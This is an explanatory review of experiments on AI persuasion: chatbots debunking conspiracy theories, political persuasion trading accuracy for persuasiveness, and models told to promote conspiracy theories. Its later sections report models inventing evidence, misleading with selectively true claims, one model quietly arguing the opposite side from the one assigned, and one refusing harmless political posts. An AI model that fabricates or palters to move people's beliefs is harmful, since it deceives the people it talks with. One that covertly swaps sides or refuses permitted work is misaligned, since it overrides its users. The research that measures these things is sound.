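# Does AI persuasion favor truth? Experiments on debunking, false persuasion and accuracy

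## The debunking experiments and the role of facts

AI persuasion means using artificial intelligence to change what people believe, most often through a written conversation. The AI systems used are large language models ("models" for short), which are trained on text and include OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. Since 2024, researchers have run experiments in which people state a belief, talk with a model that argues about it, and then state the belief again. Many people change their minds, and by more than psychologists expected from earlier attempts to correct beliefs.

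Anyone with access to a model can tell it to persuade people, and the user may be right, mistaken or lying. So it matters whether accurate arguments tend to be more persuasive than inaccurate ones. If they are, making persuasion easier should, other things equal, correct more false beliefs than it creates. Otherwise, the effect on public belief depends mostly on who gives the instructions.

"Favoring truth" has at least three meanings here, and a result about one may not apply to the others. First, true conclusions might persuade more than false ones. The truth advantage is how much further a persuader moves people when arguing for a true conclusion than when arguing for a false one. Second, accurate claims might persuade more than inaccurate ones. Claim accuracy concerns the individual statements in an argument, not its conclusion. A defense lawyer can argue for a guilty client using only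 true statements, and someone defending the reality of the Moon landings can get the dates wrong. Third, models might argue better for what is true, so that a listener who heard two of them take opposite sides would more often pick the right one.

### Measuring a change of belief

In most of the experiments, participants rate a statement before and after the conversation on a slider from 0 ("definitely false") through 50 ("uncertain") to 100 ("definitely true"). The change in belief is the difference between the two ratings, in points.

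That difference alone overstates the effect of the conversation. People qualify for a debunking experiment (debunking means arguing against a conspiracy theory to lower belief in it) by rating a conspiracy theory at 50 or higher. A few of them would have given a lower rating on another day, and their second rating tends to fall even if nobody argues with them. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Conspiracy beliefs are unsteady enough for it to matter. A researcher quoted in Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION* (2024) pointed to a study that followed Australians and New Zealanders for seven months and found that some of them moved in and out of belief.

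To estimate the effect of the argument, experiments can include a control group that goes through the same procedure but talks with the model about something else. The effect is the fall in belief in the treated group minus the fall in the control group. Part of that difference may still be politeness, because only the treated group has just heard a case against its belief and may feel some pressure to give ground. Follow-up ratings weeks later help distinguish politeness from a real change in belief.

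### The 2024 experiments

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, reported two debunking experiments with 2,190 Americans who believed conspiracy theories. Participants described in their own words a theory they found credible and the evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo summarized each answer in one sentence, and participants rated how strongly they believed it. The researchers then gave the model each person's reasons and rating and told it to "very effectively persuade" them out of the belief. The conversation had three rounds and lasted 8.4 minutes on average. The model could respond to each participant's specific evidence, which a leaflet or a stock rebuttal cannot do. Control participants chatted with the same model about the American medical system, firefighters, or whether cats or dogs make better companions.

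In the first experiment, belief fell 16.8 points more in the treated group than in the control group, and in the second, 12.3 points more. The well-known figure of "about 20%" is the share of their starting belief that treated participants lost, not the share of participants who gave up their theory. The loss was 21.4% in the first experiment and 19.4% in the second, compared with 1.0% and 2.9% for controls. In the first experiment, 27.4% of treated participants started above the midpoint of the scale and ended below it, compared with 2.4% of controls.

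The researchers contacted participants from the first experiment again after ten days and after two months and found no significant return toward their original beliefs. Even if everyone who skipped the follow-up had returned to their original belief, the effect would be 12.7 points. Politeness alone would not easily explain this. Belief also fell in conspiracy theories that the conversation had not covered. On a standard list of 15, treated participants' belief in the theories they had endorsed beforehand fell by 9.4 points. The same measure fell by 3.3 points in the control group, although nobody had argued against any of their beliefs, so the comparison was needed to isolate the effect of the debunking.

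A professional fact-checker rated 128 claims the model made in example conversations, one from each of the 11 major conspiracy topics, and found 127 true (99.2%), one misleading (0.8%) and none false. This is reassuring, but the sample is small. Even if the claims were a random sample, finding no false ones among 128 would be compatible with a rate of false claims of up to about 2%, and choosing one conversation per topic is not quite random sampling.

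In 2026 *Science* attached an expression of concern to the article. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* states that the screening rules in the manuscript did not match those in the published analysis code, and that a code-merging error had put extraneous rows into the public dataset. Costello told Retraction Watch, in *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, that no finding or conclusion would change. In September 2026 the three researchers added corrected data and a revised abstract to their public archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. The main analyses now cover 2,044 believers instead of 2,190. The reduction is still about 20%, and the abstract still reports that it persisted at two months and spilled over to other theories. The detailed figures above come from the original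 article, so some have probably changed slightly.

### Removing one ingredient at a time

In the 2024 experiment, participants talked with a tireless, polite machine that they may have taken for a neutral authority, and it gave them long answers full of facts. Any of these features might have made the AI persuasive. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) repeated the experiment, removing the features one by one.

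Their first study had 1,290 participants and used GPT-4. The second had 903, used GPT-5.2, and included a control group. The table gives the average fall in belief from before to after.

| Condition | What the researchers changed | Participants | Fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Study 1** | | | |
| Baseline | Nothing: the 2024 conversation | 333 | 10.9 |
| Overt | Told participants that the AI would try to change their minds | 132 | 9.1 |
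| Adversarial | Presented the exchange as a debate | 131 | 11.9 |
| Just-the-Facts | Told the model to inform, not persuade | 127 | 11.6 |
| Concise | Told the model to keep its replies short | 137 | 13.8 |
| Abstracted Summary | Left the participant's own evidence out of the rated statement | 164 | 13.3 |
| Belief-First Rating | Took the first rating before participants set out their evidence | 137 | 10.3 |
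| No Facts | Barred the model from using evidence or reasoning | 129 | 3.8 |
| **Study 2** | | | |
| Baseline | Nothing: the 2024 conversation | 336 | 14.6 |
| Single Message | Replaced the conversation with one tailored message | 364 | 11.8 |
| Control | Had the model talk about an unrelated topic | 203 | 1.4 |

Only the No Facts instruction reduced the effect substantially, by about 7 of the Baseline's 11 points (95% interval roughly 3 to 11). The remaining 3.8 points include some drift, which Study 1 could not measure because it had no control group. If the drift was similar to the 1.4 points among Study 2's controls, the model's persuasion without facts accounted for between 2 and 3 points. Under No Facts, 5.7% of people who started above the midpoint ended below it, compared with 16.5% in the Baseline.

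Each variant other than No Facts very likely kept at least half of the Baseline effect (a probability of at least 97% in each case). The features these variants tested could still matter, because each comparison in Study 1 could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points or more, which is over half of the Baseline effect. A feature that contributed a quarter of the effect would probably have gone unnoticed.

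The Overt condition deserves the most caution. Its point estimate is the lowest of the fact-based variants, and the data are consistent with the effect shrinking by more than half. The warning about persuasion was also only one sentence, and the instructions still described the AI as "neutral and non-judgmental". Someone who distrusted the AI's operator from the start might react quite differently.

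The Single Message result is firmer. One tailored message, with no chance to reply, had an estimated 79% of the effect of the full conversation. Further exchanges probably add something, but most of the persuasion came from the first tailored answer.

### What the No Facts instruction took away

The condition's prompt excluded more than its name suggests. The researchers told the model to make clear that it considered the theory false, but not to use counterevidence, alternative explanations, critical thinking or any other reason-based strategy. The instruction removed logic as well as facts, so the model had to respond by other means.

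Costello and colleagues had another model, GPT-4o, rate the opening message of each conversation on 16 persuasive strategies. The share of messages citing credible sources fell from 80% in the Baseline to 2% under No Facts, and the share appealing to expert consensus fell from 63% to 3%. Stories and analogies rose sharply. The model encouraged empathy in 91% of No Facts messages, compared with 54% in the Baseline, for instance by asking a believer in a 9/11 plot to think about the victims and first responders. The No Facts condition therefore changed more than the presence of facts, and some participants may have found the new messages irrelevant or faintly manipulative. The experiment cannot fully separate the effect of removing facts from the effect of replacing them with something unpersuasive.

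Two other conditions, the Just-the-Facts and Concise prompts, led the model to drop most of its rapport-building but keep its evidence. Neither detectably weakened the effect, so it doesn't seem to depend on warmth.

The strategy ratings support the same conclusion. In a statistical model that held the condition and the other strategies constant, belief fell about 4.9 points further for each standard deviation increase in factual rebuttal and 3.2 points further for each standard deviation increase in citing sources and experts. Rapport, storytelling and appeals to empathy had coefficients close to zero. However, nobody randomized these strategies within a condition, and the model attributes a loss of 16 points to the change of strategy under No Facts, when the actual loss was 8. The direction of these results is believable, but the exact split between strategies is much less so.

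The researchers extracted every specific factual claim from the conversations, 30,662 of them in Study 1 alone. The Baseline model made about 26 claims per conversation, 12 or 13 of them concrete statements about events, documents or physical evidence. Under No Facts, these figures dropped to 7 claims and less than one concrete statement. But across 1,963 conversations from both studies, the number of concrete factual statements did not predict how far belief fell. The estimated change in belief per additional statement was almost exactly zero.

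Larger reductions in belief were associated with a greater share of reasoning about what would follow if the theory were true, such as the point that a faked Moon landing would have required thousands of people to keep a secret for over 50 years. A share ten percentage points higher was associated with about 1.5 points more belief change. More moral and political commentary was associated with less belief change.

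A debunking conversation seems to need some relevant evidence, but adding more brings little. In the Concise condition, the model made about a third fewer claims with no visible loss of effect. In political persuasion, the number of fact-checkable claims a model makes (its information density) appears to matter more. Older debunking methods show a related pattern. The PsyPost article *Data from 28000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work* describes an analysis by Stasielowicz in which rebutting specific dates, timelines and numbers worked better than generally encouraging skepticism, and supplying an alternative explanation helped. He also found larger effects when the arguments addressed the same belief that the questionnaire measured. In the AI experiments, the model answers one person's stated theory and the person then rates that same theory. This is a very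 close match, which may be part of why the effects are so large.

Participants' own explanations are consistent with the experiment's results. Those whose belief had fallen mostly credited facts, evidence and logic that addressed their case, and far fewer mentioned the AI's expertise or trustworthiness. People can misjudge what changed their minds, so these explanations are supporting evidence at best.

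### Other messengers and newer theories

If people changed their minds because they deferred to AI, the effect should shrink when they think a human is writing. In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello, Spinoza-Martín and colleagues (2025) tested this with 955 participants. People who believed they were talking to a human expert changed their minds about as much as people who knew they were talking to an AI. Trust in AI does make some difference. When Costello and colleagues pooled their second study with the two from 2024, the effect was 17.4 points among people with high trust in generative AI and 10.7 points, still a large effect, among people with low trust.

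Conversations with AI have also weakened beliefs tied to political identity. Among participants in the 2024 experiments who thought that fraud had decided the 2020 US presidential election, the conversation lowered belief by 10.6 points relative to controls. The method also seems to work on theories too new to have a standard rebuttal. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* describes an experiment with 789 US adults in the days after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump. Believers had a five-turn conversation with a model designed to talk them out of the conspiracy theories emerging about the attempt.

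Much of this work comes from overlapping teams, which makes outside replication valuable. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the 2024 results in two independent experiments at Dartmouth College.

### Evidence and truth on the same side

In all of these experiments the model argued against the conspiracy theory, and most of the theories were false. Truth and evidence were therefore nearly always on the same side, so these experiments cannot separate their effects on persuasion. *Just the Facts* does not separate them either, because the model that extracted its "facts" had instructions to extract factual claims "regardless of whether they are true or false", so an invented document with a plausible date would have counted.

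In the 2024 experiments, about 26 participants (1.2%) named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's program of mind-control experiments. The model did not lower their belief, and the difference from everyone else was statistically significant. This result is only suggestive, because the group was small and the interval for their change in belief runs from a fall of 39 points to a rise of 52.

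The 2026 data allow a larger comparison. A model with web search labeled about 70% of participants' theories in Study 1 false or mostly false. Among the participants who held those theories, the Baseline conversation lowered belief by 13.4 points, compared with 11.0 for the whole sample. If the Baseline group had the same mix of theories as the study overall, belief fell by about 5 points among the remaining participants.

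A truth advantage would produce this result, but so would a model that conceded the point or argued weakly when a theory was partly right. GPT-4 had instructions to persuade, but no one designed the prompts to elicit the strongest possible case for a falsehood. A proper test has to assign the same model the false side, check that it really argues that side, and compare how far people's beliefs move in each direction.

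## Why more persuasive chatbots were less accurate

Researchers can't look up whether Britain should raise a tax, but they can check the claims a model makes when arguing for or against it. They can therefore use political persuasion to test whether the most persuasive arguments are also the most accurate. In the largest experiments so far, the most persuasive arguments often were not. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) found that the training methods and instructions that most increased models' persuasiveness also tended to make their claims less accurate.

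### Measuring persuasion and accuracy

The team, mostly from the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI models) and several universities, ran three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025. The experiments involved 42,357 UK adults, some of whom took part more than once, for a total of 76,977 participations. Each time, participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 models for nine minutes on average, and then rated their agreement again. The 707 positions were politically balanced, and the model always argued in favor of the position.

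Like the debunking experiments, these had a control group, and most of its members chatted with a model about an unrelated topic. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings, in percentage points. An effect of 9 points means the average rating ended 9 points higher on the scale, not that 9% of people changed sides.

To measure accuracy, the researchers had GPT-4o extract all 466,769 fact-checkable claims from the models' messages. A version of GPT-4o with web search then scored each claim from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate), and the researchers counted claims scoring above 50 as accurate. Two professional fact-checkers did the same for 198 messages. Their average correlated well with the automated results, at 0.87 for the number of claims and 0.84 for accuracy. However, all 198 messages came from the August 2024 version of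 GPT-4o, so this check didn't include the models whose accuracy fell most.

The method also checks claims one at a time, so it cannot detect a misleading selection of true ones. David Rand, a senior author of the study, said in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that "even arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission."

### What made the models more persuasive

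People's views shifted by 9.4 points in the average condition. Post-training (further training that changes how a finished model behaves) and prompt instructions produced the largest gains in persuasiveness.

The researchers tried two kinds of post-training on Llama 3.1, whose weights anyone can download. Training it to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment had no detectable effect. They also trained a separate model, called a reward model, to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the system generated at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.3 points to a baseline of 7.3. For the smallest Llama, the effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, which is probably the source of the abstract's figure of "as much as 51%". That made a small, cheap model roughly as persuasive as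 the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The reward model added only about 0.6 points for commercial models.

Developers' own post-training can matter more, even when persuasion isn't its stated purpose. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version. The researchers treat the two versions as the same size and attribute the difference to post-training, although OpenAI hasn't published what it changed.

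The team randomly assigned one of eight prompting strategies to each conversation. A model told only to be as persuasive as possible (the basic prompt) moved people by 8.3 points. Telling it to focus on facts and evidence (the information prompt) raised this by 27%, to 10.6 points. Moral reframing, which ties a position to the listener's values, and deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's views before arguing, both did worse than the basic prompt.

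Model size and personalization contributed less. Models trained with ten times as much computation were about 1.6 points more persuasive. Giving the model information about the participant added 0.4 points on average, and no method of personalization added more than one point.

### The number of claims

The most persuasive prompts also produced the most claims. With the information prompt, the March 2025 GPT-4o made more than 25 fact-checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other prompts. Across the eight prompts, the number of claims correlated with persuasion at 0.77, though the interval is very wide (0.09 to 0.99). Each additional claim was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion, a more certain estimate (0.23 to 0.38). Across all the conditions, the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effects, and for 75% among models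 that their developers had post-trained.

This doesn't prove that extra claims cause extra persuasion. The researchers randomized the prompts, not the number of claims, and a prompt that asks for evidence may also make replies longer, more relevant or more confident. The reward model's results suggest that the number of claims wasn't the only factor. With the reward model, the Llama models made only 1.15 more claims per conversation, which at 0.30 points each would explain about 0.35 of the 2.3 points gained. In *Just the Facts*, more concrete facts were not associated with larger falls in belief.

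### The cost in accuracy

Most of the models' claims were accurate (81% scored above 50), but the share varied widely between models and conditions. The table shows how four changes affected persuasion and accuracy.

| Change | Persuasion (points) | Share of accurate claims (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model added to Llama | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| March 2025 GPT-4o instead of August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |
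| Llama trained on persuasive conversations | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |
| Ten times more training computation, same post-training | +1.8 | +5.0 |

The most persuasive models were much less accurate when given the information prompt. With this prompt, 62% of the March 2025 GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% with the other prompts. For GPT-4.5, the share was 56% instead of 70% in the second experiment, and 72% instead of 82% in the third. The team assigned prompts at random, so the instruction itself must have caused these drops.

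The last row of the table is an exception to the trade-off. When the researchers gave open models of different sizes the same post-training, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. Accuracy fell only with particular ways of increasing persuasion. Newer commercial models were not always more accurate. In the second experiment, more than 30% of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, about 13 percentage points more than for GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had released over two years earlier.

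To estimate what someone could achieve by combining the best options, the team used a statistical model to select the 500 conversations predicted to be most persuasive. These moved people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among those who had initially disagreed. They averaged 22.5 claims each, 30.0% of them inaccurate (22.1 claims and 29.7% in the 2025 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues), or between six and seven inaccurate claims and more than fifteen accurate ones. The average conversation had 5.6 claims, 16.0% of them inaccurate, or about one inaccurate claim and between four and five accurate ones.

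The most persuasive conversations thus contained over three times as many accurate claims as the average conversation, and about seven times as many inaccurate ones. Roughly 35% of the 17 or so additional claims were inaccurate, more than double the rate in the average conversation. One possible explanation, which the news site DIGIT attributes to the AI Security Institute, is that models told to supply a lot of information run out of reliable material and start using less reliable material.

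### Whether the false claims did the persuading

The second experiment tested whether misinformation made the models more persuasive. Some participants talked to the largest Llama model with the information prompt, and others talked to the same model with the same prompt plus explicit instructions to use fabricated information. The added instructions raised the share of inaccurate claims by 2.5 percentage points but did not increase persuasion. The estimated effect was 0.73 points lower (95% interval −1.74 to 0.28, p = .157). Hackenburg and colleagues take this as some evidence that the inaccuracy was a byproduct of the push for information, and not the reason the push persuaded people.

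The result is evidence against the idea that permission to lie makes a chatbot much more persuasive. With about 3,600 participants, the interval rules out all but a very small benefit from adding this instruction to this model. The result is much weaker evidence about the effect of a false claim, because the instruction barely changed how many false claims the model made. Even in a conversation with 20 claims, an increase of 2.5 percentage points is only half a false claim more. A well-chosen lie could be very persuasive, and the experiment would probably not have detected the effect. It's also unclear whether Llama mostly ignored the instruction or invented things that the automated checker failed to catch.

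In a second analysis, which compares all the conditions, those with more inaccurate claims were not more persuasive than others with the same total number of claims. The association was clearly negative in two of the four sets of conversations and indistinguishable from zero in the other two. In the third experiment, each additional accurate claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points, and each additional inaccurate claim with almost none. This may not mean that accurate claims are more persuasive, because the conditions also differed in other ways. The strongest negative association comes from conversations that included some very small models, and a weak model may be both inaccurate and unpersuasive without one causing the other.

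These results don't show whether true conclusions have an advantage, because most of the positions concerned what the government should do, and people who agree on every relevant fact can still disagree about that. If a model moves one group toward a policy and another group away from it, the experiment can't show that either change was an error.

### Election campaigns

Elections pose the same difficulty, but they let researchers compare how accurately models argue for opposing sides. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues randomly assigned participants to talk with a model that advocated one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 US presidential election, the 2025 Canadian federal election or the 2025 Polish presidential election (*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, *Nature*, 2025). They ran a further experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelics.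 The conversations changed candidate preferences more than video advertisements typically do. According to the *Nature* commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, effects in the US experiment were strongest when the model supported a candidate the participant had opposed, and when it discussed policies instead of personality.

As in the British experiments, the models persuaded mostly with relevant facts and evidence, not with sophisticated psychological techniques. The *Science* commentary *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* also reports that a model was substantially less persuasive when it was told not to make factual claims.

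In all three countries, models advocating the right-wing candidate made more inaccurate claims. Nature Asia (2025) quotes a comment by Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai that AI persuasion can exploit imbalances in what models "know", and that inaccuracies can spread unevenly even when the instructions demand truthfulness. If that is the cause, telling a model to be accurate does not ensure that it will be, or that it will be equally accurate for all users.

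This gap between the sides shows that the accuracy of an AI's argument can depend on which side it has to take, even when both sides get comparable instructions. It is not a truth advantage, because candidates are not true or false, and less accurate claims for one candidate do not settle who would govern better.

### Newer models against expert debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first released June 2026) measured accuracy again with newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Models and people competed to persuade participants in 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included world championship debaters, whom the models beat by 6.0 points on British policy questions.

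The models made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to roughly the debaters' message length and speed, they made only about 12 and became 4.2 points less persuasive, which left them about as persuasive as coached debaters. This is better evidence than the earlier comparison of prompts that the volume of information matters. But the limit also made the messages shorter and slower, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the number of claims.

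Some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. Since the models as a group were clearly more persuasive than the humans, a model probably doesn't have to be less accurate than human experts to be more persuasive. But the experiments did not directly test whether the 2025 trade-off persists. The models had the information prompt, which had lowered accuracy before, in all the policy conversations, so there was no other prompt to compare it with. The differences in accuracy also don't establish that the most persuasive of the newer models were the least accurate.

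The study suggests that listeners do little to reward accuracy. Across 13 human and AI conditions, the total number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, unlike in the third experiment of 2025, where inaccurate claims seemed to add almost nothing. Participants also seemed largely unable to tell when a persuader was unreliable. The share of inaccurate claims correlated at just 0.05 with their sense that their partner had "lied or made things up", and their feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

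## Models told to argue for false conclusions

In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) assigned models to argue for or against conspiracy theories to test directly whether AI persuasion favors truth. They call arguing for a conspiracy theory "bunking", the opposite of debunking. They ran four experiments with 3,996 US adults. Their July 2026 revision, retitled *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, added the fourth experiment and slightly changed some figures from the January version.

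Each participant named a conspiracy theory they felt unsure about and explained why they partly believed and partly doubted it. Only people who rated the theory between 25 and 75 out of 100 could continue. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a model that argued for the theory or one that argued against it.

The study tested both debunking and bunking on undecided people, who have room to move in either direction. If it had used believers for debunking and skeptics for bunking, any gap between the two effects might have come from other differences between those groups rather than from the arguments. But the results may not apply to people who have made up their minds, since a model that can move someone from 50 to 64 may not be able to move someone who starts at 5.

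### Equal shifts in both directions

In the first two studies, the researchers told the model to make the most compelling case it could, to argue as a confident expert, and to invent evidence if that helped. The bunking and debunking instructions differed only in which side the model had to argue. Study 1 used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed, and Study 2 used the standard version. In Study 3, the researchers stopped allowing the model to invent evidence and added a truth constraint, which told it to persuade using only accurate and truthful arguments.

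| Study | Model | Participants | Belief change after bunking (points) | Belief change after debunking (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4o without safeguards | 1,092 | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| 2 | Standard GPT-4o | 814 | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| 3 | Standard GPT-4o with truth constraint | 818 | +4.6 | −11.0 |

In Studies 1 and 2, arguing for a conspiracy theory ("bunking") changed belief about as much as arguing against it ("debunking"). Neither difference was statistically significant, and the confidence intervals make an advantage for debunking of more than about 4 points unlikely in either study. OpenAI's safeguards made no detectable difference, because standard GPT-4o argued for the theories just as readily. Belief in conspiracy theories that the conversation hadn't covered also rose after bunking and fell after debunking.

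These studies had no control group that discussed an unrelated topic. This matters less than in the debunking experiments because participants started near the middle of the scale, so their ratings were less likely to drift in one direction.

Conspiracy theories are also an imperfect stand-in for falsehoods. The researchers counted 91% of the theories as false. Even if all the others were true, including them would shrink the measured advantage of truth by less than a fifth, so they can't explain why the effects were equal. A more serious problem is that people have argued for popular conspiracy theories in books, films and websites for decades, and models have learned from much of this material. A false claim that nobody has defended might be harder to argue for.

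Participants in these two studies preferred the AI that promoted the theory. In Study 1, they rated its arguments 4.11 out of 5 for strength, compared with 3.84 for the debunking AI, and 6.15 out of 10 for new information, compared with 5.14. They also found it more collaborative and no more biased. Study 2 had the same pattern. Trust in generative AI rose after both kinds of conversation, but more when the AI had promoted the theory. According to one sentence in the July revision, which pools all four studies, the debunking AI received higher ratings. The revision's discussion section still describes a preference for the AI that promoted the theory, so the pooled sentence may have the direction reversed.

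Participants probably preferred the bunking AI partly because it agreed with something they already half believed, while the debunking AI challenged it. They evidently didn't rate the bunking AI lower for misleading them. Across the four studies, people who trusted AI more shifted their beliefs further in whichever direction the model argued.

### What the truth constraint changed

With the truth constraint, bunking raised belief by only 4.6 points, while debunking remained about as effective as before. The drop had two causes.

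First, the model did not try to promote the theory in 14.8% of the bunking conversations, whereas it failed to argue against the theory in only 0.5% of the debunking conversations. The researchers read 60 of these bunking conversations and found that the model had often started presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by 14.4 points in these conversations, which lowered the average.

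Second, the model was less persuasive even when it complied. Its compliant conversations had an effect of between 7 and 8 points, which is 64% of the effect of standard GPT-4o in Study 2. So about 4 of the roughly 7 points that bunking lost between the two studies came from weaker persuasion, and about 3 came from conversations in which the model didn't promote the theory. The paper's discussion attributes the drop largely to non-compliance, but on these figures non-compliance explains slightly less than half of it.

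A model limited to accurate claims may be more willing to promote a theory that has some real evidence behind it, and such a theory may also be harder to debunk. Costello and colleagues therefore took the conversations in which the model agreed to promote a theory and compared them only with debunking conversations about theories it would also have agreed to promote. Bunking was still 3.1 points weaker than debunking (95% interval 0.1 to 6.1). This truth advantage is plausible, because a persuader limited to accurate claims should find fewer good ones for a false conclusion. But the result is only just significant, and the researchers did not plan the analysis in advance.

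Study 3 was also a separate experiment, run without its own preregistration on a sample about eleven years younger on average than those in Studies 1 and 2. Its participants probably weren't just harder to persuade, because debunking worked about as well on them. It is less clear which part of the new prompt mattered, because the researchers removed the permission to invent evidence and added the demand for accuracy at the same time. No group had a prompt with neither the permission nor the demand, so some of the difference may come from removing the permission.

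The constraint has a weakness as a safeguard, because someone who wants to mislead people won't include it. The developer would have to build it into the model, and the model would have to follow it even when a user asked for the opposite. The researchers present the constraint as a proof of concept.

### Misleading with accurate claims

The truth-constrained model still raised belief in theories that were mostly false. One way to do this is paltering, or misleading someone with statements that are each true. For example, a model arguing that the CIA killed President Kennedy could truthfully say that the CIA withheld information from the Warren Commission, the official inquiry into the assassination, and that a committee of the US House of Representatives concluded in 1979 that there had probably been a conspiracy. But the same committee also concluded that the CIA was not involved, and its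 case for a conspiracy relied heavily on a sound recording that a National Academy of Sciences panel rejected in 1982.

A persuader can use accurate claims to support a false conclusion by choosing which evidence to mention. Any large event leaves behind some odd coincidences, official mistakes and withheld documents. A listener who takes a list of them as a fair sample of the evidence will overestimate how well they support a conspiracy theory.

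Even without an instruction to be truthful, the model in Study 1 argued for conspiracy theories mostly with claims that weren't plainly false. An automated fact-checker gave low accuracy scores to 26.5% of those claims, compared with 11.8% of the claims the model made when debunking. In the quarter of pro-conspiracy conversations with the most accurate claims, belief still rose by 10.7 points in Study 1, 11.5 in Study 2 and 5.1 in Study 3. Models can therefore raise belief in a conspiracy theory without making frequent false statements. However, those conversations may have covered theories with more real evidence behind them, so the figures don't rule out that sticking to accurate claims makes a model less persuasive.

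### Differences between models

Study 4 randomly assigned 1,272 participants to one of four newer models. Each model had its developer's default safeguards and permission to invent evidence. The table shows the results when the researchers told the models to promote the theory. Compliance means the model argued for the theory in its first substantive reply.

| Model | Compliance | False claims | Belief change after bunking instruction (points) |
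|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 21.4% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

When told to raise belief in a conspiracy theory, GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations and refused outright in another 15.6%. Belief fell by 14 points. Because listeners hardly ever heard GPT-5.2 argue for a conspiracy, this result reflects the model's behavior and doesn't show how people respond to such arguments.

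There is no consistent sign of a truth advantage among the other three models. When debunking, Claude lowered belief by 17.1 points, Grok by 18.5 and Gemini by 25.3, so Gemini was more persuasive when arguing for the truth and Claude when arguing against it. The share of Claude's claims that were false was less than half that of Grok's or Gemini's, yet Claude raised belief at least as much. The models differ in many other ways, but this fits the British political experiments, in which telling a model to fabricate information did not make it more persuasive.

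Newer models have since overtaken all four. Grok 4 came out in July 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) dates from November of that year, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) shows that GPT-5.2 had a successor by March 2026. Several other tests, mostly on later models, have measured whether models will produce misleading material, but not whether that material changes anyone's mind.

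Whether models refuse depends heavily on the request. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, February 2026) reported that GPT and Claude models almost never agreed to persuade people on subjects such as radicalization, while Gemini 3 Pro agreed to almost anything. Claude's refusals on extreme topics evidently did not extend to the conspiracy theories in Study 4. *An update on our election safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the next version, Opus 4.7, responded appropriately in 94% of simulated conversations with people trying to run influence operations. Anthropic ran that test itself, and it concerns elections.

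In *InfoOps Bench*, Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026) asked 17 models to write social media posts promoting claims from Russian, Chinese and Iranian state-backed sources, excluding any that a fact-check had found true. Anthropic's models were the most resistant. Claude Opus 5 passed on the claim at full strength or made it worse in 13.2% of responses, compared with 44.5% to 53.6% for three versions of GPT-5.6 and 63.8% for Gemini 3.6 Flash. This reverses the order of OpenAI and Anthropic in Study 4. Some of Claude's resistance was general caution about political posts, since Opus 5 fully complied with only 70% of requests to write about harmless facts, such as France hosting the 2024 Olympics. The GPT-5.6 models complied with at least 95%.

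The ten models in *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) showed almost none of this caution when asked to write a post supporting a false claim. Claude Opus 5 refused 0.6% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 refused 2.4%, and the other eight, including GPT-5.5, never refused. But when *DeflectBench* (2026) asked four models for openly fallacious arguments, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 refused most requests. Claude seemed to refuse outright when the claim it had to argue against was true, and to comply but add disclaimers when the claim was disputed. A ranking of developers based on one of these tests is unlikely to hold on another.

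Most people who ask a chatbot about a rumor haven't told it to mislead them, and popular chatbots do fairly well by default. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), six of them debunked false narratives from Russia, China and Iran about three-quarters of the time, across 30 questions.

### Where truth had the edge

Debunking produced more large shifts in belief than bunking did, a difference that the averages don't show. In Study 1, debunking moved 16% of participants by 40 points or more, while bunking moved 8% that far. Bunking more often produced small and moderate shifts. It persuaded many people that a theory might have some truth to it, while debunking led a smaller number to largely abandon theirs. The pattern was the same in Study 4. Part of the gap may come from the scale. Participants assigned to debunking in Study 1 started at 55 on average,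 and someone who starts above 60 can fall by 40 points but can't rise by 40.

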